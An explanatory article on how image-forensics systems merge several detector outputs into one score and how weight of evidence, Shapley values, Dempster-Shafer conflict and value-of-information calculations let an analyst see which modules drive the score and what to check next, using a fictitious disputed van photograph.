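# Using explanations of combined forensic tool output to direct expert investigation

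## What does an analyst receive when several forensic tools are combined into one score?

Image forensics is the study of which device took a picture, what software processed it, and whether anybody altered it. Most processing steps leave invisible traces in the file, and over about twenty years researchers have written many programs that each look for one kind of trace. Forensic systems increasingly run several of these programs on one item and merge the results. A module is any program or data source that feeds the merged result. The combined score is the merged number or verdict, and the analyst is the person who uses the score to help make a decision. Some systems also supply a module-level explanation, which is a statement of how far each module supports or contradicts the combined conclusion.

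### One photograph and four modules

Suppose one side in a lawsuit offers a photograph of a van at a loading bay as proof that the van was there on a certain day. The other side says somebody pasted the van in. An analyst runs the file through a system with four modules.

The noise detector measures the faint grain that a camera adds to a picture. This grain differs between cameras, so a region that came from another camera may stand out. Verdoliva (2020) warns in the survey *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* that the strength of the noise alone can easily mislead. The tampering-map detector is a neural network that colours each part of the picture according to how likely it is to be altered. The compression-history check looks for traces of repeated JPEG compression. When someone edits part of a JPEG and saves it again, the untouched background typically shows signs of two compressions and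 the edited part does not. The metadata check reads the camera model, date and software names stored in the file. A skilled forger can rewrite those fields, and social networks routinely remove them.

A plain fusion system merges the four results and gives the analyst only a score of 0.86, on a scale from 0 (authentic) to 1 (manipulated).

### Why combine tools at all

No single tool detects every kind of image manipulation. Verdoliva gives the example of a copy-move detector, which can find an object duplicated within one picture but not an object inserted from a different picture (splicing). A convincing forgery also tends to need several operations, which leave several traces. The tools are also fallible, which is a reason to run two of them even on the same trace.

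In *A Framework for Decision Fusion in Image Forensics*, Fontani, Bianchi and colleagues (2013) combined five JPEG tools and tested the result on 70 originals and 70 forgeries that students had made by hand with ordinary editing software. Their score is essentially the average share of forgeries caught as the permitted false alarm rate rises from zero to 30%, so guessing would score 0.15. The best single tool scored 0.559 and their fusion method scored 0.745. But a simple rule that flagged a picture whenever any tool did scored 0.536, slightly worse than the best single tool.

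### What goes missing in the merge

Fontani and colleagues combined tools using Dempster-Shafer theory, which discards the conflict between their outputs. Each tool divides one unit of belief between "trace present", "trace absent" and "don't know". Suppose one tool puts 0.8 on present and 0.2 on don't know, while another, looking for the same trace, puts 0.7 on absent and 0.3 on don't know. The rule multiplies the beliefs pairwise, so the contradictory pair, present and absent, takes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the total. The rule then discards that 0.56 and rescales the remaining 0.44 to add up to one, which leaves about 0.55 on present, 0.32 on absent and 0.14 on don't know.

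A single tool with a weak result could have produced the same three numbers, so the analyst cannot tell whether two highly confident tools contradicted each other. Fontani and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict is "no longer visible after fusion". They suggest recording the amount of conflict discarded, since a very high value may mean that the picture breaks the assumptions some tool relies on.

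Other fusion rules have the same trouble in a less tidy form. Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Guess, Escalate*, a position paper with several authors from a company in the field, complain that the final score of a detector ensemble is often opaque and gives little idea of which cues produced it. For the van photograph, 0.86 could mean four modules leaning mildly the same way. Or it could mean this:

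| Module | Result on the photograph | Bearing on "manipulated" |
|---|---|---|
| Noise detector | Grain on the van differs from grain on the wall behind it | Supports |
| Tampering-map detector | Strong patch over the van, faint patch over a hedge | Supports |
| Compression-history check | Same history across the whole frame | Contradicts |
| Metadata check | Camera and date as claimed, no trace of editing software | Contradicts, weakly |

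The table is a bare module-level explanation. A fuller one would put a number on each row.

With the table, the analyst can consider separately whether the conclusion is right and which evidence to examine personally, two questions that the score alone doesn't separate. The table is more useful than the score for the second question. The analyst might open the tampering map and check whether the patch follows the outline of the van or extends into the foliage, because such maps sometimes pick out natural texture. Or the analyst might ask why a pasted van would have the same compression history as its background.

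Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* that a system can return the correct label while crediting the wrong detector, a verdict "right only by accident". This matters in a dispute over evidence because the analyst may have to defend the reasons as well as the result. A court may also want to know more than whether an image was manipulated. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) defines image authentication as determining whether a picture accurately represents the original data by defined criteria, where it came from, or both. An unaltered photograph taken a week before its claimed date would pass all the pixel-level tests and still mislead.

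### The vocabulary of being right and wrong

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If the noise detector flags 60 of every 100 manipulated photographs and 10 of every 100 authentic ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of manipulation. Whether a flagged photograph is probably manipulated also depends on how common manipulation was to begin with.

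Those 10 flagged authentic photographs are false positives, which can outnumber correct alarms when forgeries are rare. If an office checks 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are manipulated, the same detector raises 30 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

A calibrated probability matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. If the 0.86 is calibrated, about 86 of every 100 photographs that receive it are manipulated. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident, even if it separates forgeries from originals well. Boato and colleagues write that forensic confidence scores are rarely calibrated, and that nobody knows much about how they behave on unfamiliar material. An analyst should therefore hesitate to read 0.86 as "86% likely" without evidence of calibration from the vendor or the laboratory.

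A module is out of scope for material it was not built to analyze. Li and colleagues give the example of a face-manipulation detector running on a picture with no visible face. Such a detector still returns a number, sometimes a high one, and a fusion rule that does not check for scope will include it in the combined score. The van photograph has no face, so adding a face-swap detector to the four modules could only add noise to the score.

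The remaining two terms describe the analyst. Over-reliance is following the system's advice when it is wrong, such as reporting a genuine photograph as a forgery because the screen shows 0.86. It overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own examination. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right, perhaps because the metadata look clean and the analyst has been misled by false alarms before.

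### The same arrangement outside image forensics

Face and fingerprint searches work in a similar way. A police database returns a ranked list of candidates, each with a similarity score, and a human examiner compares the top candidates with the trace. If the search uses several fingers, video frames or matching algorithms, each candidate's score combines their results. A high score might come from one excellent print and two smudged ones, or from moderate agreement across all three, and an examiner would want to look at different things in each case. The modules here all test whether two traces come from the same person, whereas those in the photograph case look for different kinds of damage.

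A bank's fraud system scores a card payment almost at once from signals such as the amount, the merchant, the distance from the last purchase and whether the customer has used the device before. Payments that score above some threshold go to a reviewer, often with a short list of the signals that raised the score. The customer can often confirm or deny the payment, so the bank can compare its scores with what happened and correct them. An image analyst usually can't check scores this way, because the truth about a disputed photograph may never be known.

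DNA profiling is the simplest case. A laboratory measures a set of loci, which are places on the genome where people commonly differ. For each locus, it can compute a likelihood ratio that compares the suspect with an unrelated person as a source of the sample. If the loci are independent, multiplying these ratios gives an overall ratio that can reach the billions. Each locus acts as a module, and a single locus that disagrees with the rest is worth examining because a degraded sample can lose part of a profile. The laboratory can use population data to estimate roughly how common each variant is, but image tools have no comparable reference for how often an authentic photograph of a hedge, for example, triggers a tampering map.

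### From hand-written rules to agents

Verdoliva dates one of the first studies of fusion in image forensics to 2006. More systematic work followed in the early 2010s and relied heavily on rules written by people. Fontani, Bianchi and colleagues set out to summarise the output of several tools automatically in *A Dempster-Shafer Framework for Decision Fusion in Image Forensics* (2011), and their 2013 version added a table of which traces can occur together. Only five of the eight combinations of three JPEG traces can occur, so output showing one of the other three is a sign that some tool has erred.

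Rules of this sort take a lot of work to maintain. Ghaffari Hadigheh and bin Sulong (2017), in *Feature base fusion for splicing forgery detection based on neuro fuzzy*, found tuning an earlier rule system by hand too time-consuming and used a learning algorithm to set the rules for three tools instead. But trained systems can perform poorly on kinds of forgery missing from their training data. In the 2013 experiments, a trained classifier recognised one class of forgery with 77.2% accuracy when it had seen examples of that class, and with 18.7% accuracy when it had not.

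One reasonable argument for merging the outputs of several tools into one display is that it can help people without forensic training interpret them. *Operation-wise Attention Network for Tampering Localization Fusion* (2021) builds on the Image Verification Assistant, which shows the tampering maps of several methods, and adds a learned combination of them, partly for journalists and fact-checkers who lack that training.

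The largest organised effort came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which launched a Media Forensics programme in 2016. Its successor, Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor, looked for errors of meaning as well as statistical traces. DARPA's *SemaFor* page gives the example of a generated face with mismatched earrings. In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, a briefing to prospective contractors, programme manager Turek (2019) called for a "single fused score" together with a unified summary of the evidence. The programme aimed to detect 80% of falsified items at a 10% false-alarm rate in its first phase, and 90% at a 5% rate in its third.

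The programme's evaluators were doubtful about the fused score. *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations* (Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues, 2025) reports on 111 evaluation tasks covering images, video, audio and text, and on pilots with military, law-enforcement and media users. The tools did well on wholly AI-generated images but caught only 47% of pasted-in material, which is what the van is alleged to be. Early designs that merged all results into one confidence number confused pilot users, especially when the tools disagreed. Users preferred separate results, even conflicting ones, as long as they came with some context. Uncertainty about which tools to apply and how to read conflicting results led some users to over-rely on the tools and others to disregard valid output. This feedback covers what users liked and struggled with, and a different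 sort of test is needed to show whether separate results lead to better decisions.

Since 2025 much of the research has moved to agents, which are language models that choose which forensic tools to run and weigh the results. Most can also process images. In *UniShield* (2025) the model mainly inspects the picture and routes it to a suitable expert detector, depending for instance on whether it shows logical inconsistencies or low-level artefacts. *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (2025) lets the model call noise and artefact tools during its analysis. The agent in *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) has 22 tools and drops lines of inquiry that their results refute. *AgentFoX* (2026) adds a written forensic report. *FRAME* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller network instead of a language model to predict which combination of tools will work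 best on a given picture, and it keeps each tool's contribution available for inspection. However, it needs the suspected type of manipulation as an input, so someone must already have a suspicion.

Li and colleagues run seven detectors on a picture. A separate language-model auditor for each detector reads its output alongside a short card describing what the detector is for, and discards the output if it is out of scope or incoherent. A final model, the judge, checks the remaining outputs for conflicts and names both a verdict and the detector it considers decisive. They chose these stages because detectors often run on material outside their scope, and because their reports can be wrong or contradict one another. When they tested the design against plain fusion, plain fusion raised a great many false alarms on authentic pictures. The analyst using such a system receives a conclusion and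 an argument for it, both generated by a model.

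## How is a combined score broken down into supporting and contradicting modules?

A language model can explain a combined result in a written argument. Another way to explain it is to calculate a number for each module, positive if the module's result supports the conclusion and negative if it contradicts it, so that the numbers add up to the combined result.

A combined score can be broken down by module only if the system keeps a separate result for each one. Verdoliva describes three levels at which a system can merge its tools. Some systems pool the tools' raw measurements and train a single classifier on them, so no module has its own result. Others pool yes-or-no answers, which don't show how strong each result was. The third level, merging the tools' scores before any yes-or-no decision, is a compromise between the two and best suits a breakdown by module.

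### From Bayes' rule to weight of evidence

Let H be the hypothesis that a photograph is manipulated, and E the result that a module returned. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis in light of E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall frequency of the result. What remains is a statement about odds, meaning a probability divided by its complement (a probability of 75% is odds of 3):

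odds after E = odds before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The final fraction is the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log odds after E = log odds before E + log likelihood ratio

The last term is the weight of evidence. It is positive when the module's result is more probable for a manipulated photograph than for an authentic one, negative when it is less probable, and zero when it is equally probable for both. If the modules are independent within each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply and their weights add. This condition requires that one module's result not help to predict another's, both among authentic photographs and among manipulated ones.

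The statistician I. J. Good writes in *Weight of Evidence* (1985) that Alan Turing used this arithmetic for codebreaking in 1941. Turing named the unit of weight the "ban". A weight in decibans, or tenths of a ban, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good thought that one deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight that people could perceive. Likelihood ratios of 2, 5, 8 and 20 come to about 3, 7, 9 and 13 decibans.

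Good also gave a theoretical argument for using the logarithm. It requires that a weight depend only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and that the final probability depend only on that weight and the initial probability. Good showed that any measure meeting both conditions must be a function of the likelihood ratio. If weights must also add, that function must be the logarithm, apart from the choice of unit. *Impact of model choice on LR assessment* (2015) points out that the logarithmic scale's symmetry is a practical advantage for courts, since exchanging the prosecution's hypothesis for the defence's changes only the sign of the weight.

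*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) proposed using these weights to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Its survey of research on how people explain things found that people tend to explain why one thing happened instead of another, whereas most explanation software gives reasons for the prediction alone. A weight of evidence always compares two hypotheses. An earlier paper, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), gave a small example with a classifier of breast-tissue samples. The classifier labelled one sample malignant because the cells' concavity and compactness counted very strongly for that label, even though their radius and area counted slightly against it.

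### The photograph, module by module

Suppose a laboratory has tested the four modules used on the disputed van photograph on many pictures with known histories, and has worked out how much more often each result occurs on manipulated pictures than on unmanipulated ones. The likelihood ratios in this table are fictitious.

| Module | Likelihood ratio for "manipulated" | Weight (decibans) | Bearing |
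|---|---|---|---|
| Noise detector | 20 | +13 | Supports |
| Tampering-map detector | 8 | +9 | Supports |
| Compression-history check | 1/5 | −7 | Contradicts |
| Metadata check | 1/2 | −3 | Contradicts |
| All four, if independent | 16 | +12 | Supports |

If the analyst begins with even odds, the odds of manipulation are now 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94.1%.

Most of this confidence comes from the noise detector. Without it, the combined likelihood ratio is 16/20 = 0.8 and the probability is 44.4%, so the remaining evidence slightly favours an authentic photograph. Without the tampering map, the ratio is 2 and the probability is 66.7%. An analyst with time for only one module would have good reason to check the noise detector.

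The 94.1% also depends on the even starting odds. If the photograph came from an office where 50 of every 1,000 pictures are manipulated, the starting odds are 1 to 19 and the final odds are 16 to 19, a probability of 45.7%, even though the modules' weights are the same. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore display the starting odds separately from the weights. They interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners while they used the method to explain a classifier of news articles, and seven struggled with starting probabilities during the tutorial. Some also confused a negative weight with a negative measured value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

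The same paper recommends showing only the most relevant items when there are many, for instance those with a weight above 2 or below −2, a rule of thumb from Good. This could badly mislead the reader of a module-level explanation. In natural logarithms the four weights are about 3.0, 2.1, −1.6 and −0.7, so that cutoff would show both supporting modules and neither of the contradicting ones.

A contradicting module is not necessarily faulty. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, cites a theorem of Turing's that when weights of evidence follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of their average. If a module's results favour the truth by 9 decibans on average, their standard deviation is also about 9, so roughly one result in six will point the wrong way even when the module is working correctly. Some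 disagreement among four modules is therefore normal, and an analyst should probably be more surprised if they never disagree.

The size and sign of a weight also depend on which two hypotheses are being compared. Suppose the grain on the van differs from the grain on the wall because the phone's software sharpened the van and smoothed the background. The noise detector's result might then be 20 times more probable for a pasted van than for an unprocessed photograph, but no more probable than for a photograph the phone enhanced automatically. Its weight would be 13 decibans in the first comparison and zero in the second. A display with rows only for "manipulated" and "authentic" cannot show this, so the analyst has to think of the third possibility.

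Sometimes the analyst knows that a module's result is irrelevant. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each weight by an importance factor that the person deciding can set. In its example, a clinician looking at an image of a skin lesion would give dense hair a factor of zero, even if the model gave it a high weight. An image analyst could do the same with a module that is out of scope. If a social network had removed the van photograph's metadata, finding no trace of editing software would mean very little, and the analyst could set the factor for that row to zero. The factor is a matter of judgement, so the analyst ought to record it along with the reason.

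### When two modules read the same trace

The total of 12 decibans is valid only if the four modules are independent. If the neural network behind the tampering map learned to look for changes in grain, it would respond to much the same trace as the noise detector, and multiplying 20 by 8 would count that trace twice.

If the two results together have a true likelihood ratio of 25, not 160, combining them with the compression and metadata checks gives 25 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 2.5, which is a probability of 71.4% from even odds. Using 160 would give 94.1%. The difference is due to the overlap between the two results, even though each module's likelihood ratio was correct.

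The correct procedure for dependent modules is to ask what each one adds to those already counted. For two modules:

weight of both = weight of the first + weight of the second, given the first

If the noise detector comes first, it contributes 13 decibans. The tampering map then adds a factor of 25/20 = 1.25, or about one deciban, which is the smallest change Good thought a person could notice. If the tampering map comes first, it contributes 9 decibans and the noise detector adds 5. The total is 14 either way, but the rows of the explanation look quite different, and nothing in the photograph determines which order is right. In the extreme case, the second module repeats the first and adds nothing. Good makes the same point about trials, where evidence used a second time has a weight of zero.

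Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the inputs can affect the weights. They suggest basing the order on known relationships between the inputs or, if there are none, choosing it at random or sorting the inputs by weight. Calculating the conditional weights requires a statistical model of how the modules behave together, which needs far more data than testing each module alone. The usual shortcut, naive Bayes, treats the modules as independent. If they are not, it can easily overstate the evidence, for example by giving a total of 12 decibans when the evidence is worth 4.

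There are cheaper remedies. Fontani and colleagues recommend discarding the less reliable of two tools that look for the same trace in the same way. Another option is to learn from data how much each module should count. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) does this for two ways of comparing writing styles, using a formula of this kind:

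log likelihood ratio = a + b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂

The method, logistic regression, fits a, b₁ and b₂ to separate cases with known answers as well as possible. If two modules usually overlap, the fit can reduce both multipliers. In the photograph case, multiplying the first two weights by about 0.63 would reduce their sum from 22 decibans to 14.

Each term in the formula is also a row in a module-level explanation. However, the multipliers reflect the average overlap across the training cases, and the overlap on one photograph may be larger or smaller. When two modules are closely related, the regression can give one of them a negative multiplier to correct for the other. That module would then appear to contradict the conclusion even though its result, taken alone, supports it.

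### Shapley values and removing one module

Many fusion systems don't simply add weighted scores. A neural network that takes in four scores may respond to the noise score differently depending on the metadata, so the noise score has no fixed weight. The Shapley value can divide the output of any such system among its modules. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, and SHAP, a popular explanation method, applies it to machine-learning models.

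To calculate it, start with no modules, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when a given module enters. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order. With four modules there are 24 orders. In symbols, if v(S) is the system's output when it has only the set of modules S, and there are n modules in all, then module i receives

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

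where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of modules in the set. The factorials count the orders in which exactly those modules come before i.

When the output is the log odds and the modules are independent, the order of the modules makes no difference. The tampering map adds 9 decibans whether it comes first or last, so its Shapley value is its weight of evidence. If the modules overlap, the Shapley value averages a module's contribution over the possible orders. With a joint likelihood ratio of 25, the noise detector adds 13 decibans if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 9. The tampering map adds 9 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5.

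On the probability scale, order matters even for independent modules. Starting from 50%, the tampering map raises the probability by 38.9 percentage points if it comes first and by 27.5 if it comes last. These are the figures for all four modules, again treated as independent:

| Module | Points added if first | Points added if last | Shapley value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise detector | +45.2 | +49.7 | +44.0 |
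| Tampering-map detector | +38.9 | +27.5 | +29.6 |
| Compression-history check | −33.3 | −4.6 | −20.2 |
| Metadata check | −16.7 | −2.9 | −9.2 |
| Sum | +34.1 | +69.6 | +44.1 |

The probability rose by 44.1 points, from 50% to 94.1%. Only the Shapley values add up to that increase, apart from a small rounding difference.

Leave-one-out removal gives the same values as the "if last" column. It compares the system's output with all the modules to its output without one of them. This takes much less computation than exact Shapley values, because it needs one extra run per module rather than the output for every combination of modules. Four modules have 16 combinations, and an agent with 22 tools would have more than four million, so in practice software estimates Shapley values from a sample of orders. An analyst can also use removal to check whether the conclusion would hold if a module turned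 out to be wrong.

But removal on the probability scale understates contradicting modules when the probability is already close to 100% and has little room to rise. Taking away the compression check raises the probability from 94.1% to 98.8%, and this difference of 4.6 points looks negligible beside the tampering map's 27.5. In decibans the two modules contribute −7 and +9, which are similar in size. The compression check also makes the chance that the photograph is authentic nearly five times as large, 5.9% instead of 1.2%. Good raised this objection to measuring support by differences in probability. A rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1 are both a quarter, but the second ends in certainty. If a fusion system already works with log likelihood ratios, there seems little reason to explain it in percentage points.

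Removing one module at a time also fails when modules duplicate each other. Suppose a system contains two copies of the noise detector and correctly counts their shared evidence once. Removing either copy changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a value of zero, even if that evidence decides the case. The Shapley value is better because it gives each copy half the credit, but it can still mislead, since a strong trace shared among five modules appears as five weak ones. An analyst would need to see the effect of removing the whole group, which requires knowing which modules belong to it.

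Both methods also require a decision about how to represent an absent module. When a system multiplies likelihood ratios, an absent module has a ratio of 1. A neural network with four inputs still needs a value for the missing one, such as the module's average score or its score for another photograph. Different choices can give different explanations of the same output, and some choices produce combinations of scores that no real photograph would.

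Weight of evidence requires a model of how often each result occurs under each hypothesis. When the system is a black box, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate these frequencies from the system's own labels for examples rather than the true labels. The resulting weights therefore describe what moves the system towards "manipulated". If the system is often wrong, they may provide little information about what distinguishes manipulated photographs.

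The group also compared the methods' stability by making small changes to the inputs and measuring how much the explanations changed. On all but one benchmark dataset, weight of evidence was at least as close to the preferred level of sensitivity as SHAP and a similar method, LIME. The test suited weight of evidence well because the model was a naive Bayes classifier, which already calculates the frequencies the method needs.

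### Keeping conflict apart from ignorance

The total weight can be zero because the modules' evidence cancels out or because no module found anything informative. For example, likelihood ratios of 5 and 1/5 multiply to 1, as do two ratios of 1. The analyst ends up at 50% in both cases, although strong evidence on both sides is very different from no evidence.

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Fontani and colleagues used for their fusion system, gives separate numbers to these two situations. Suppose both modules address the single question of whether the van is pasted in. The noise detector puts 0.8 of its belief on "manipulated" and 0.2 on "don't know". The compression check puts 0.8 on "authentic" and 0.2 on "don't know". The pairwise products are:

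| | Compression: authentic (0.8) | Compression: don't know (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: manipulated (0.8) | 0.64, conflict | 0.16, manipulated |
| Noise: don't know (0.2) | 0.16, authentic | 0.04, don't know |

The conflict is 0.64, and rescaling leaves 0.44 on "manipulated", 0.44 on "authentic" and 0.11 on "don't know". If the photograph is instead a tiny, heavily compressed copy, and both modules put all their belief on "don't know", the conflict is zero and the combined "don't know" is 1. An analyst who sees both the conflict and the combined "don't know" can tell the two photographs apart, if the system stores the conflict before rescaling.

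The theory also has a simple way to handle an unreliable tool. The system multiplies the tool's beliefs by a reliability between 0 and 1 and moves the remainder to "don't know". If the compression check has a reliability of 0.5 on files of this kind, its 0.8 on "authentic" becomes 0.4 and its "don't know" becomes 0.6. The conflict with the noise detector falls to 0.32, and the combined result is 0.71 manipulated, 0.12 authentic and 0.18 don't know.

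Tools that look for different traces need an extra step, because one trace can be present and another absent without any contradiction. In the system of Fontani and colleagues, two such tools produce no conflict until the system applies its table of which traces can occur together. If two traces exclude each other and each tool assigns 0.8 to the presence of its trace, the impossible pair receives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is the conflict value. The accuracy of that value therefore depends on the accuracy of the table.

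This approach has the advantage of not needing a starting probability of manipulation, which is often unknown. The difficulty is deciding how to set the beliefs. Fontani and colleagues looked at how each tool's scores were distributed on original and tampered pictures, then drew simple curves to convert scores into beliefs. They report that small changes to the curves made no significant difference. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the reliabilities, the performance score varied with a standard deviation of only 0.02. So the method tolerates rough inputs, at least for ranking forgeries above originals, which is a weaker property than calibration.

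Double counting is also a problem. If one module repeats another's report of 0.8 for "manipulated" and 0.2 for "don't know", the combined belief in "manipulated" rises from 0.8 to 0.96. Fontani and colleagues therefore require their tools to rely on different principles, though they note that Dempster-Shafer theory has no rigorous definition of independence.

Weight of evidence is the more natural choice for a court that expects likelihood ratios. The conflict figure could still be worth showing beside it, to warn readers when a moderate total comes from modules that strongly disagree.

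### Turning raw scores into likelihood ratios

Detectors do not normally return likelihood ratios, and their scales vary widely. In the tool descriptions that Li and colleagues supply to their agents, one detector of AI-generated images returns a positive or negative number whose sign gives the verdict. Another returns a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the boundary. A tampering detector returns the average of the highest 1% of pixel values in its map. Adding these numbers or comparing their sizes would be meaningless.

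Even a score between 0 and 1 can mislead about whether a module supports or contradicts manipulation. Suppose the tampering-map detector gives the van photograph a score of 0.4. If that score is read as a probability, the odds of manipulation are 0.67, which would put the module on the contradicting side. But suppose the laboratory finds that 16% of manipulated photographs and only 2% of authentic ones score close to 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and the module supports manipulation quite strongly. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), which combines several specialised detectors of fake speech, makes the general point that converting a score to log odds does not turn it into a log likelihood ratio.

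A calibrated probability is closer to what is needed, but it includes the base rate of the pictures used for calibration. If half of those pictures were manipulated, the starting odds were 1 to 1 and a calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If only a tenth were manipulated, the starting odds were 1 to 9 and the same score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 81. A system that multiplied the modules' odds without first removing the base rate would count that rate once for every module.

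Forensic scientists have a standard remedy. Morrison (2021), in *Tutorial on logistic-regression calibration and fusion*, explains how to convert a score into a likelihood ratio by fitting a line to the scores of cases with known answers:

log likelihood ratio = a + b × score

The constant a shifts the scores, and the multiplier b stretches or shrinks them. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) gives the example of a hypothetical system whose likelihood ratios are all ten times too large, which calibration corrects by subtracting 10 decibans. If four independent modules each had this error and it went uncorrected, their combined likelihood ratio would be 10,000 times too large.

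A straight line may not calibrate the scores well enough. In simulations where the true likelihood ratios were known, *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) found that suitable scores calibrated this way came reasonably close to the true values, although a more flexible method came closer. *Bi-Gaussianized calibration* says that the results of logistic regression "may be far from perfectly calibrated" and proposes reshaping the scores instead. All of these methods need examples with known answers that resemble the case, and such examples are scarce for disputed photographs.

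A detector's score also depends on the condition of the file. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) notes that the same picture often circulates online in several processed copies, and that one detector may give them significantly different scores. Its method estimates the quality of each copy and gives less weight to scores from degraded ones. A likelihood ratio of 20 that a laboratory measured on camera originals may therefore not apply to a copy of the van photograph that came through a messaging app. The laboratory would have to retest the noise detector on such copies.

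## How does the breakdown tell an analyst what to check next?

A breakdown by module shows which results produced the combined score. To choose a check, the analyst also needs to know what decision depends on the score, how likely each module is to be wrong about this file, and how much time or money it would take to find out. It may not be worth checking a heavily weighted module if nothing is likely to discredit it, or a doubtful one if the decision would be the same without it.

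### The order of questions

Scope is a sensible first check, because the analyst can often settle it by comparing a module's description with the file. For example, if a platform has removed the van photograph's metadata, dropping the metadata check raises the total from 12 decibans to 15. Some systems try to check scope automatically.

The analyst can then look for conflict among the remaining modules and ask whether one innocent cause would explain it. In the photograph case, the phone could have automatically enhanced the image before saving it, which would explain both the difference in grain and the uniform compression history. If the tampering map also responds to grain, the enhancement would discredit both supporting modules. Only the two contradicting modules would remain, with a combined likelihood ratio of 1/10, and the probability of manipulation would fall from 94.1% to 9.1%.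 The analyst can now test this specific explanation, which is more useful than generally suspecting that some module is wrong.

The analyst then needs to know which module would change the decision if a check discredited it, what independent check exists, and how much time and money that check would take. Decision theory combines these considerations in a quantity called the value of information.

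### What a check is worth

Taroni, Bozza and Aitken apply this kind of reasoning to laboratory work in *Decision analysis in forensic science*. They propose a model for deciding whether to perform a test that combines uncertainty about the facts with a judgement of how desirable each consequence would be. Their example comes from forensic genetics.

Suppose that wrongly reporting the van photograph as manipulated would cost 10 units, and missing a real manipulation would cost 1. These numbers express a value judgement, which the office should make and not the software. If p is the probability of manipulation, then

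expected cost of reporting "manipulated" = 10 × (1 − p)

expected cost of not reporting it = 1 × p

The two expected losses are equal when p is 10/11, so the analyst should report "manipulated" only when p is above 90.9%. At the present 94.1%, the expected loss is 0.588 for reporting it and 0.941 for not reporting it. The analyst would therefore report it, but the margin is small. If the analyst began with even odds, reaching the threshold of 10 to 1 takes 10 decibans of evidence, and the evidence totals 12 decibans.

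The value of a check is the amount by which it lowers the expected cost:

value = lowest expected cost now − Σ P(r) × lowest expected cost after result r

The sum runs over the possible results r, and "lowest" means that the analyst takes the action with the lower expected loss for each result. The value cannot be negative, because the analyst is free to ignore the result, but it must still be weighed against the resources the check uses.

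Suppose a check has a 10% chance of discrediting the noise detector, meaning that it would show the grain difference to be no evidence either way. The probability of manipulation would then fall to 44.4%, and the analyst would not report manipulation, at an expected cost of 0.444. In the other 90% of cases the check upholds the noise result and the probability rises to 99.6%. Reporting manipulation then has an expected cost of only 0.036. The expected cost with the check is

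0.10 × 0.444 + 0.90 × 0.036 = 0.077

The check cuts the expected loss from 0.588 to 0.077, so it is worth 0.511 units, about a twentieth of the loss from a false accusation.

Suppose another check has a 30% chance of discrediting the metadata module. If it does, the probability of manipulation rises to 97.0%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 92.9%. The analyst reports manipulation in both cases, so the expected loss stays at 0.588 and the check has no value, even though it is three times as likely to find a fault as the earlier check.

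The following table adds invented figures for the other two modules.

| Module checked | Chance of discrediting it | Probability of manipulation if discredited | Probability if upheld | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise detector | 10% | 44.4% | 99.6% | 0.511 |
| Tampering-map detector | 10% | 66.7% | 97.2% | 0.267 |
| Compression-history check | 50% | 98.8% | 89.5% | 0.079 |
| Metadata check | 30% | 97.0% | 92.9% | 0 |

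The compression check is worth examining because confirming it would lower the probability to 89.5%, just below the threshold, and stop the accusation, while discrediting it would only strengthen a conclusion the analyst already accepts. An analyst who looks only for faults in the supporting modules could miss the value of confirming a contradicting one.

The chance of discrediting a module will often be a rough guess. This matters little for the noise detector, because the check's value is 5.11 times that chance, so even a 2% chance would make it worth 0.10 units. An analyst can therefore often rank the checks without knowing the chances precisely.

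The ranking changes after each result. If the first check discredits the noise detector, the tampering map is the only supporting module left. Even if the analyst then discredited both contradicting modules, the probability would rise to only 88.9%, still too low to report manipulation, so there would be little reason to look for faults in them.

### Why the later probabilities must average to the present one

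The 99.6% in the noise example may look surprising, since the check only upheld a result that the analyst had already counted. It follows from a rule of probability:

P(manipulated) = Σ P(r) × P(manipulated | r)

Among 1,700 photographs with the same evidence as this one, a 94.1% probability of manipulation means that 1,600 would be manipulated and 100 authentic. The noise check would discredit the module for 170 of them, of which about 76 would be manipulated and 94 authentic. Of the remaining 1,530, about 1,524 would be manipulated. The check splits the photographs into two groups without changing how many are manipulated overall, so the average of 44.4% and 99.6%, weighted by group size, must be 94.1%.

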